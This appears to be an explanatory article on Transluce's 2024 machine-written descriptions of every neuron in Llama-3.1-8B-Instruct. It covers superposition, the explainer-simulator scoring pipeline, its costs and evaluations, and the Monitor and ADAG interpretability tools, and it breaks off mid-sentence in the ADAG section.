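# Transluce's automated descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its case for analysing neurons

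## Neurons, learned features and automated description

On 23 October 2024 the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published a machine-written description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model whose weights Meta lets anyone download. A neuron is a small unit of the network that is active on some texts and not others, and its description is a phrase about the texts that activate it. One begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning". Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng, Daniel D. Johnson, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann wrote the accompanying report, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Transluce also released an explainer, a language model trained to write such descriptions.

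Transluce released the neuron descriptions as part of its launch. In an open letter, its founders, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, said they aimed to build open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. By scalable they meant that AI systems should take over the inspection work that researchers were doing by hand. They wanted openness because companies that build AI have a commercial interest in whether it is judged safe, and so should not be the main judges. They planned to start in public, on models with downloadable weights, and to take the methods to the leading developers and to governments once outsiders had vetted them. The free catalogue of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, was a first step in that plan.

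### Neurons in a gated transformer

Llama is a transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the stream is a running sum of what the layers have computed. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. Each neuron produces a single number for each token, called its activation.

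In older networks a neuron took one weighted sum of its input and passed it through a fixed curve. Llama uses a gated design, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced under the name SwiGLU, and in which each neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z) \times (w_2 \cdot z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

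Here z is the residual stream just before the MLP, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and never outputs less than about −0.28. The first factor, SiLU(w₁·z), therefore works as a gate. If w₁·z is 3, the gate's value is about 2.86, so a second factor of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and −2 gives about −5.7. If w₁·z is −3, the gate is nearly shut at about −0.14, and the same second factors give only about −0.28 and 0.28. Because w₂·z can be positive or negative, a gated neuron can be strongly active in either direction, whereas the activation of a neuron with the common ReLU curve, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can only be positive or zero.

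The sign of a neuron's activation matters because the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). A negative activation subtracts that vector, which can push the model towards quite different words. Transluce therefore describes the two signs, or polarities, separately. Choi and colleagues show one neuron whose most positive activations fall on mentions of the eastern Sierra and of beers from the east coast, and whose most negative ones fall on Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Not every neuron uses both polarities in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examine a neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model whose gate opens only when its activation is negative. It promotes the word "John",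 both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or 458,752 in all. Two polarities apiece make 917,504 things to describe.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Describing neurons one at a time makes most sense if each responds to one recognisable thing. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, found that the neurons they examined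 in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts, usually called features, than it has neurons by spreading each one over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, in which the presence of one feature makes others that share part of its direction appear slightly present too.

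In the smallest case, a network stores two features in a single number h: "is written in French", with strength f₁, and "mentions a dog", with strength f₂. It can store h = f₁ − f₂, read the first back as h whenever h is positive, and read the second back as −h whenever h is negative. A French text of strength 0.9 with no dog gives h = 0.9, and both readings are right. If the text also mentions a dog with strength 0.4, h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in only one out of ten thousand, so the network fits two features into one dimension and rarely misreads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for this case. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear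 decoder loses at least half the variance of each.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn this kind of trick on their own. They trained one to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it kept more than two and let their directions overlap. The networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear which findings carry over to real networks.

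Polysemantic neurons can be observed directly, but their existence does not establish superposition, which is a theory of why they exist. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may keep its features at right angles to one another and still have polysemantic neurons, because the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe how training can also favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition, because it lowers the loss. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2,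 about 0.69.

### Learned features

If neurons mix concepts, one remedy is to look for the unmixed concepts with a second network. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the activations of a layer as a vector x and rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

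A decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations from the features' directions dᵢ:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The SAE learns the W and b terms, along with the directions, by minimising the squared difference between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The squared difference makes the features represent x accurately, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers find out afterwards what a feature responds to, much as they would with a neuron.

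Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained on eight billion activation vectors, learning sets of 512 to 131,072 features, and found many features that were far easier to interpret than the neurons. They concluded that the neuron is the natural unit of computation in the network but not a natural unit for human understanding. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

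Results like these led much of the field to SAEs and their relatives. Shone and Dunlap give two more reasons for the move: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons at once. A laboratory that chose to describe neurons in October 2024 was therefore departing from the trend. In 2026 several groups reopened the question, including Arora, Wu and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from Transluce and Stanford.

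### Describing neurons with a language model

Transluce adapted its method from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons.

The procedure began with exemplars, text excerpts on which a neuron activates unusually strongly. GPT-4, as the explainer, received these as lists of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. A fluent description can still be wrong, and hundreds of thousands of them were too many for people to check, so GPT-4 also served as a simulator. It received the description and a text, without the true activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. Each prediction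 was an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gave to each number. If it gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, for example, the prediction was 7. The simulation score compares these predictions with the true activations.

The score is a Pearson correlation. With a for the true activations, p for the predicted ones, and a bar for the mean of each,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

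where t runs over the tokens. It is 1 when predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions.

In an invented example, the four tokens "a new learning algorithm" have true activations of (0, 0, 8, 2). A simulator given the description "terms from machine learning" might predict (0, 1, 7, 3). The true activations have a mean of 2.5 and deviations from it of (−2.5, −2.5, 5.5, −0.5). The predictions have a mean of 2.75 and deviations of (−2.75, −1.75, 4.25, 0.25). The products of the two deviations at each token add up to 34.5. The squared deviations add up to 43 for the true activations and 28.75 for the predictions. The square root of 43 × 28.75 is about 35.2, so the correlation r is 34.5 / 35.2, or about 0.98. A worse description, such as "the first and last words of a phrase",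 might produce the predictions (5, 0, 1, 4), for which r is −9 / 27.0, or about −0.33.

| Predicted activations | True activations | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 7, 3) | (0, 0, 8, 2) | 0.98 |
| (5, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 8, 2) | −0.33 |
| (3, 3, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 8, 2) | 0.97 |

The predictions in the last row of the table, (3, 3, 4, 3), are 3 where the neuron is inactive and 4 where its activation is 8, yet they score almost as well as the careful ones. This is because adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them by a positive factor does not change the correlation. One strong activation can also dominate the result, as "learning" does here by contributing 30.25 of the 43 in the sum of squares. A high score therefore means that a simulator can use the description to find the tokens on which a neuron is most active, but not that anyone could predict how active it will be.

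GPT-4's descriptions scored badly even on this forgiving measure. Choi and colleagues give the average score in the 2023 work as 0.151. A correlation of 0.151 means that the predictions capture about 2% of the variance (0.151 squared), even after the best possible rescaling. Just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons not very interesting. Human-written descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's. Scores also rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 revised its description after coming up with counterexamples. The low average could be due to the explainer or to the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short description.

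A description of this kind also covers only the texts that activate a neuron and omits the effect the neuron then has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-2 descriptions by checking whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts that fit its description, and then whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

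One way to get better descriptions is to let the explainer run experiments. Schwettmann had co-led work on such a system, MAIA, before Transluce existed. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes how MAIA uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images to propose inputs for a neuron in a vision model, examine the activations and design the next test. Choi and colleagues considered such long exchanges too resource-intensive for a whole language model. They kept the simpler loop of explaining, simulating and scoring, and set out to make each step efficient enough to run on every neuron in Llama.

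## How Transluce made and tested the descriptions

### Collecting exemplars

Choi and colleagues first ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and on ten billion tokens of web pages from the FineWeb collection. They used both because Llama learned from web text before it became a chat model, so its neurons might respond to either kind of text. Each text had at most 95 tokens, including 30 for the standard opening of Llama's chat format. That left 65 tokens for a web excerpt, which the model received as though a user had typed it.

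For every neuron, Transluce recorded the highest activation in each text and kept the texts with the largest values as exemplars. The texts with the most negative activations formed a separate set. Transluce divided the texts into three equal parts. It gave the explainer exemplars from the training part, used the validation part to choose between descriptions, and reserved the test part for a final check. Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, a guide to the code, says the computation takes about 64 hours on two A100 graphics processors and the exemplars take up 427 GB.

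### Writing several candidates and keeping one

The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Choi and colleagues suspected the numbers in OpenAI's token lists broke up the text and made it hard to follow, so they left the text whole and marked the most active tokens with double curly brackets, as in "the {{learning}} rate". The prompt contained 10 to 20 exemplars and one worked example, taken from a set of 19 puzzles that OpenAI had written with known answers.

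A single attempt often misses the pattern. Transluce therefore sampled k candidates for each polarity of each neuron, changing the exemplars and the worked example from one attempt to the next so that the candidates would differ, and kept the one with the highest simulation score. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for the positive side of L31/N8883, which is neuron 8,883 in layer 31:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
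|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The exemplars include "ABLE" in a notice to shareholders and "stabilito" in an Italian passage about black holes. They share no subject, so the candidates that name a subject fail. The third candidate seems to come from misreading the fragment "stab" as a sign of a stability theme. If Transluce had sampled only one description, it would have had a four in five chance of publishing a nearly useless one for this neuron.

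### A small model as the simulator

To score a candidate, Transluce gave the simulator the description and 25 texts that the explainer had not seen: the neuron's 20 strongest exemplars from the validation part and 5 random texts. It then computed one correlation over all the tokens in the 25 texts. Transluce included the random texts to penalise broad descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

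Transluce had about 23 million descriptions to score, with 25 candidates for each of 917,504 polarities. OpenAI's simulation method, which gives a large general model a long prompt, was too slow for that many. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on examples of this task) to output a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token.

This training needed accurate descriptions paired with true activations, but accurate descriptions weren't readily available. Transluce first trained a rough simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing each exemplar with a candidate description picked at random from those GPT-4o-mini had written. Many of these candidates were poor, but the rough simulator was good enough to rank candidates for 2,000 more neurons. Transluce then trained a second simulator on the top-ranked candidate for each of those neurons and used it for scoring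 from then on.

### Training better explainers

Transluce also used the scores to improve the explainer through distillation, which here means training a model on the best outputs of an earlier one so that it needs fewer attempts. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, and Transluce fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned version then wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron in Llama, and Transluce put the best of each 25 in the published database. Transluce fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an explainer only afterwards, using the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

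| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Model whose neurons Transluce described | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| First explainer | GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning |
| Explainer behind the published database | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on best-of-50 descriptions |
| Later explainer, whose weights Transluce released | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on best-of-25 descriptions |
| Simulator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned in two stages |

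The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Transluce still published the GPT-4o-mini descriptions, because it could generate them faster through OpenAI's paid service than by running Llama on its own processors.

### What it cost

GPT-4o-mini read 50.8 billion tokens and wrote 595 million, for $15,951. The simulator took 2,891 GPU-hours, for $5,174. Dividing the total by the number of neurons gives the figure that Transluce quotes:

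$$\frac{\$15{,}951 + \$5{,}174}{458{,}752} \approx \$0.046 \text{ per neuron}$$

Each neuron has two descriptions, so each description cost about 2.3 cents. Most of the money went on processing input, because each candidate took about 2,200 tokens of input, nearly all of them exemplars, and only about 26 tokens of output. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the exemplars and of fine-tuning, though at the same hourly rate collecting the exemplars would add only a few hundred dollars.

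The open research group EleutherAI estimated a lower cost for its own pipeline. It calculated that interpreting 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with a Llama 3.1 model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is between 0.1 and 0.6 cents a feature. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents a feature. Transluce's price falls between EleutherAI's and that of the earlier methods because it covers 25 scored attempts at each description.

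### Against a human annotator

Choi and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random, with one polarity of each, and compared the automated descriptions with a person's. Four experts first described a few neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, an author of the report, then described all 100. This annotator saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not its descriptions, and could revise a description after checking its simulation score on the validation texts. The work took six hours.

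On the test texts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. For the reinforcement learning neuron, a typical case, the automated description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74.

The set-up partly favoured the human annotator, since Transluce picked the best scorer of the four and let that person tune descriptions to the metric. But the annotator wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. Scores rise fastest over the first few attempts, so part of the 0.06 gap may come from the number of tries. The extra tries hardly matter to someone who wants a catalogue, because a machine can easily make them, but they considerably weaken the evidence that GPT-4o-mini understands neurons better than an expert does.

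The simulator is a more serious worry, because Transluce had trained it on descriptions from an explainer much like the one under test. Choi and colleagues therefore scored the same descriptions again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training and used OpenAI's simulation prompt. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the machine's descriptions and 0.34 for the person's, and the machine's scored higher on 65 neurons. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The machine's lead shrank but remained, so the first simulator's familiarity with machine wording probably does not explain all of it. Both comparisons measure how well language models can use the descriptions, and people might rank them differently.

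### How far the method improved on earlier ones

The 0.61 score is not directly comparable with the 0.151 of Bills and colleagues, because the two come from different subject models, texts and simulators. Changing only the simulator lowered the score of the same 100 descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. OpenAI's prompt format also scored above 0.151 when Choi and colleagues used it in their set-up, so some of the rise is not due to better descriptions.

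Comparisons within the pipeline provide better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, brackets scored higher than lists of tokens and numbers under both the fine-tuned simulator (2,000 neurons) and the prompted one (100 neurons). This advantage may depend on using a weak explainer. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) tested several formats on OpenAI's neurons and found clear gains over the original format with GPT-3.5, but no significant overall difference with GPT-4.

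Adding more worked examples and telling the explainer to reason step by step both lowered the descriptions' scores, although these changes often help language models. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the candidate descriptions more alike, leaving less to choose from. They acknowledge that this cannot fully explain the effect of the worked examples, which lowered scores even with a single candidate.

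Sampling more candidates helped in a very regular way. The average score of the best of k candidates followed a power law that levels off at a ceiling, a curve of the form

$$s(k) = s_\infty - c\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where s∞ is the ceiling and c and α are positive constants. If α were 0.5, for instance, four times as many candidates would halve the distance to the ceiling. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores for up to 25 candidates, and it correctly predicted those for 26 to 50. This lets a laboratory estimate what a larger budget would buy, and the answer is soon "not much". Distillation did better, because it raised the ceiling itself. Fifty samples from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored as well as about 150 from the original model. The second round, from GPT-4o-mini to Llama, added much less.

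An outside group, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), later tested the published descriptions in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled 2,560 neurons from the same Llama model and gave each neuron's description to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, the highest rate of any method in the study. The group also generated ordinary descriptions from Transluce's activation data, without Transluce's sampling and selection, and these passed 85.6% of the time. The sampling and selection therefore improved the pass rate by about four points on a fairly easy test.

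Choi and colleagues did not compare their neuron descriptions with descriptions of SAE features, so their scores cannot show that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features. The pipeline could handle SAE features with modest changes to the code. They argue that neuron descriptions are already useful without the expense of training SAEs, and they leave the question of which units suit which task to later work.

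Scores also vary widely around the averages. Mean scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. In layers 14 to 18, 30 and 31, the neurons form two groups, one with good descriptions and one with poor ones. It is therefore worth checking the score beside a description before relying on it.

### What the scores can miss

The best of 25 candidate descriptions on the validation texts could have scored highest partly by luck. When Choi and colleagues checked 100 neurons on the test texts, the scores differed from the validation scores by only 0.04 on average, so luck plays a small part.

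The mix of texts is a bigger problem. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that a sound measure must mark a description down for being too broad or too narrow. They imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. If a test uses only pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet", since every pet is an animal. Pearson correlation passed their checks, but scoring on a mix of top-activating and random inputs, which Transluce adopted from OpenAI, failed them. Five random texts could be too few. If one text in a hundred mentions an animal that is not a pet, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five will show that "animal" is too broad. The inactive tokens within the exemplars give some further protection against broad descriptions. After trying out the descriptions in its own interface, Transluce also listed more precise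 descriptions, and a score that rewards precision, among the improvements it needed.

A high score may also reflect something that only the simulator can use. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise this objection to simulation scores in general in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, because the simulator is itself an opaque language model. Fine-tuning strengthens the objection, because a simulator could learn that an odd phrase tends to go with a certain pattern of activation. Best-of-25 selection would then favour that phrase whether or not a person could make sense of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest training a future simulator on activations that people predict from the descriptions. They also note that human and machine descriptions tend to score well on the same neurons, which they call a good sign but no guarantee.

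### Weaker activations and several meanings

Transluce took each neuron's exemplars from the texts that activate it most strongly. An example command in its guide keeps the top 100 texts out of a million. Choi and colleagues noticed that a neuron's description may not fit when the neuron matters to a particular answer at a much weaker activation. They said the same pipeline could describe weaker activations too, but left that for later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. That supports a focus on strong activations, but 3% is a much wider band than the one Transluce sampled.

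Separating a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can still mix different patterns. An activation is positive when the gate and the second factor have the same sign, whether both are positive or both negative, and negative when their signs differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's texts by the four sign combinations, and give an example from the last layer of OLMo-7B, another open model. The neuron's output vector points towards the word "again". Its strongest positive activations reach 3.48 and show no obvious pattern, but when both factors are negative, "again" is often the right next word, for instance after "once". Those activations never exceed 1.58, because the gate is nearly shut, so they would be missing from a list of the strongest positive exemplars, which is the kind of list Transluce uses. Gerstner and Schütze present this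 as a single case, and it is weak evidence of how many of Llama's neurons behave the same way.

A single phrase may not be enough to describe a polysemantic neuron, even when it only has to cover strong activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises Transluce's method, among others, for giving each neuron one description. PRISM gathers 1,000 strongly activating texts, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM's descriptions covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. But the five descriptions are not necessarily all accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, PRISM's best description for each GPT-2 neuron averaged 0.85 at picking out texts that activate it, while the average over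 all five was only 0.65. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into parts, checks each part against the neuron's activations and then revises it.

### The effect a neuron has

Like OpenAI's, Transluce's descriptions don't cover how a neuron affects the model's output. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and see the descriptions as inputs to other methods that trace causes. The omission matters most for steering, where someone picks a neuron by its description and expects a certain change in the model's behaviour.

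Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions match a neuron's effect on Llama's output. They forced a neuron's activation to a high value, let Llama continue open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other neurons. A language model then read the first neuron's description and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Transluce's descriptions did worse on this test than descriptions based on a neuron's effect on the output. The simplest way to produce such output-based descriptions is to multiply the neuron's output vector by the matrix that Llama uses to turn its final state into scores for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores are those the neuron most promotes and suppresses, and an explainer summarises them. This takes one matrix multiplication and no corpus of texts,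 but it can miss what some neurons respond to, such as a position in the text, because no token expresses it. Even the best methods matched only 45 to 50% of MLP neurons to their effects, which suggests that single neurons are hard to steer with, even when they are described well.

Knowing both what activates a unit and which words it promotes can be more informative than knowing either alone. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a unit is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the unit relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

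A description based on the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron leads the model to write. The Llama neuron L28/N2760 promotes "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password cracker. Shone and Dunlap point out that its description in Transluce's database does not mention John, so someone searching there for neurons that lead Llama to write "John" would not find it. The texts that activate it look unrelated until one knows which word comes next.

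## Monitor and ADAG, two tools built on the descriptions

On the same day as the descriptions, Transluce released Monitor, a web interface for investigating why Llama gave a particular answer. A user talks to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inspects the neurons behind a reply and changes some of them to see whether the reply changes. ADAG, which followed in April 2026, automates more of the work. It finds the neurons that mattered to a set of answers, groups them and labels each group.

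### One question in Monitor

In Transluce's main example, a user asks which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, and Llama wrongly picks 9.11. Monitor can list the neurons that were most active on the text. It normalises each activation, measuring it against the neuron's own range, because some neurons produce much larger numbers than others. It can also list the neurons that contributed most to a chosen token of the reply, using an estimate called attribution:

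$$\text{attribution} = e \times \frac{\partial z}{\partial e}$$

Here e is the neuron's activation, and z is the score that Llama gives the chosen token before it converts scores into probabilities. The derivative ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes with e. If e is 4 and each extra unit of activation raises z by 0.5, the attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so setting the activation to zero should lower z by about 2. This is an approximation because the rate may change between 4 and 0. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every neuron, while measuring the drops directly would take a separate run for each one.

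The list shows each neuron with its description. Clicking on a neuron opens a viewer with pages of exemplars, where the user can check whether the description fits.

A list of hundreds of neurons is hard to read, so Monitor has an "AI linter", named after the tools that flag suspicious lines in computer code, which groups neurons with similar descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, and an embedding model turns the result into a vector whose direction reflects its meaning. A clustering algorithm merges descriptions whose vectors point in similar directions. GPT-4o-mini then writes a title for each cluster and rates how similar its members are. The procedure doesn't check the title against the neurons' activations, so a cluster built from poor descriptions can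 still get a convincing title.

For the number question, the clusters included the September 11th attacks and Bible verses. Americans write September 8 and September 11 as 9/8 and 9/11, and people usually cite verses 8 and 11 of a ninth chapter as 9:8 and 9:11. In both cases the 11 comes after the 8, which suggests how these associations could lead Llama to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

To test such an idea, the user types in a concept, and Monitor searches for neurons whose descriptions are close to it in meaning. It then clamps those neurons, holding their activations at a fixed value while Llama writes. By default it clamps 500 neurons (about 0.1% of Llama's neurons) to suppress a concept and 50 to strengthen one.

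### Did Bible verses cause the mistake?

Transluce ran 1,280 number-comparison queries to see whether suppressing these concepts helped in general.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set of concepts | 77% or 79% |

Transluce's write-up gives both figures for the combined set, in different places. Either way, including the other concepts added little to the effect of zeroing the Bible-verse neurons alone. Zeroing just those neurons cut the number of wrong answers from about 576 to about 307, a change far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. This shows that the neurons Monitor found under "Bible verses" affect how Llama compares numbers.

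It doesn't show that Llama errs because it mistakes the numbers for Bible verses. Transluce itself suggests two other explanations. The neurons may distract Llama, in which case removing any strongly active but irrelevant concept would help. Or they may be polysemantic, with "Bible verses" describing only one of the things they respond to. A neuron that is active on verse numbers might also be active on section headings or software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8, and that other role could be what causes the error.

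Zeroing random neurons is a weak control against both explanations, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given question and zeroing them changes little. A stronger control would zero the same number of neurons that are just as active on the question but have unrelated descriptions. It would also help to separate pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order gives the wrong answer, from pairs such as 9.2 and 9.3, where it gives the right one. If verse order is the cause, the gain should come from pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

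Transluce also warns that it found the concepts and tested them on the same examples. Concepts chosen because they stood out on certain questions may well do better on those questions than on new ones.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same mistake in the same model and located it elsewhere. Llama compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly 95% of the time in its chat format and every time in a "Q: … A:" format, but never in a plainer format that ended in "Answer:". The numbers were the same each time, so an association between 9.11 and the Bible alone cannot produce the error. Llama answered correctly when Sandoval replaced the layer 10 attention output in a failing run with the output from a plain-format run. Replacing the layer's MLP output in the same way did not help.

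Sandoval also found that, in the question-and-answer format, Llama correctly judged 8.7 bigger than 8.12 and 3.4 bigger than 3.25, although verse order gives the wrong answer for both. But Sandoval tried only five pairs, Llama made the error on only two, and the repair worked on one, so this is weak evidence about number comparison in general. Both accounts could be partly right, since attention in layer 10 may determine how active the Bible-verse neurons in later layers become. Comparing those neurons' activations across the formats would test this.

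In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented this as a case where Monitor had helped researchers understand why models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that Monitor helped them find a set of neurons whose removal makes the mistake less common.

### Other uses of Monitor

Transluce also demonstrated steering on a question about the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini and on a story about Alice and Bob. These examples show what a user can do with Monitor, but they do not measure how often steering works.

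Dasdan and colleagues collected Monitor's neuron rankings and clusters for 54 ordinary prompts, all of them moral questions. Of these, 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description matched a fixed list of terms, and only about 5% of the neurons Monitor showed did. The highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third in the ranking for trolley questions and ninth for the others. Several of the most prominent descriptions and cluster titles referred instead to the setting of the question, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

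This could mean that the setting shapes Llama's moral judgement, or only that neurons respond to the words in the text. Dasdan and colleagues ranked neurons by activation without changing any, so they make no claim about causes. The September 11th neurons are ambiguous in the same way, because they might activate whenever a text contains "9.11", whatever the question. Ranking by attribution reduces this problem, and ADAG uses attribution throughout.

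### How ADAG groups and labels neurons

In Monitor, a person decides which clusters matter and what they do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, wanted to automate that judgement for circuits, the small sets of neurons that account for an answer. ADAG starts with a set of related prompts and keeps the neurons whose attribution to Llama's likeliest next tokens passes a threshold. For each neuron and prompt it then computes an attribution profile, made up of two lists of numbers:

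$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = e \times \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial e}$$

The input list estimates how much each earlier token i, represented by the vector xᵢ, contributed to the neuron's activation e. The output list uses Monitor's formula to estimate how much the neuron contributed to the score zⱼ of each likely next token j. Unlike the 2024 descriptions, a neuron's profile therefore covers both what activated it and how it affected the output.

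ADAG puts two neurons in the same group if both parts of their profiles are similar. It measures the similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, c, by the angle between them, counts negative values as zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

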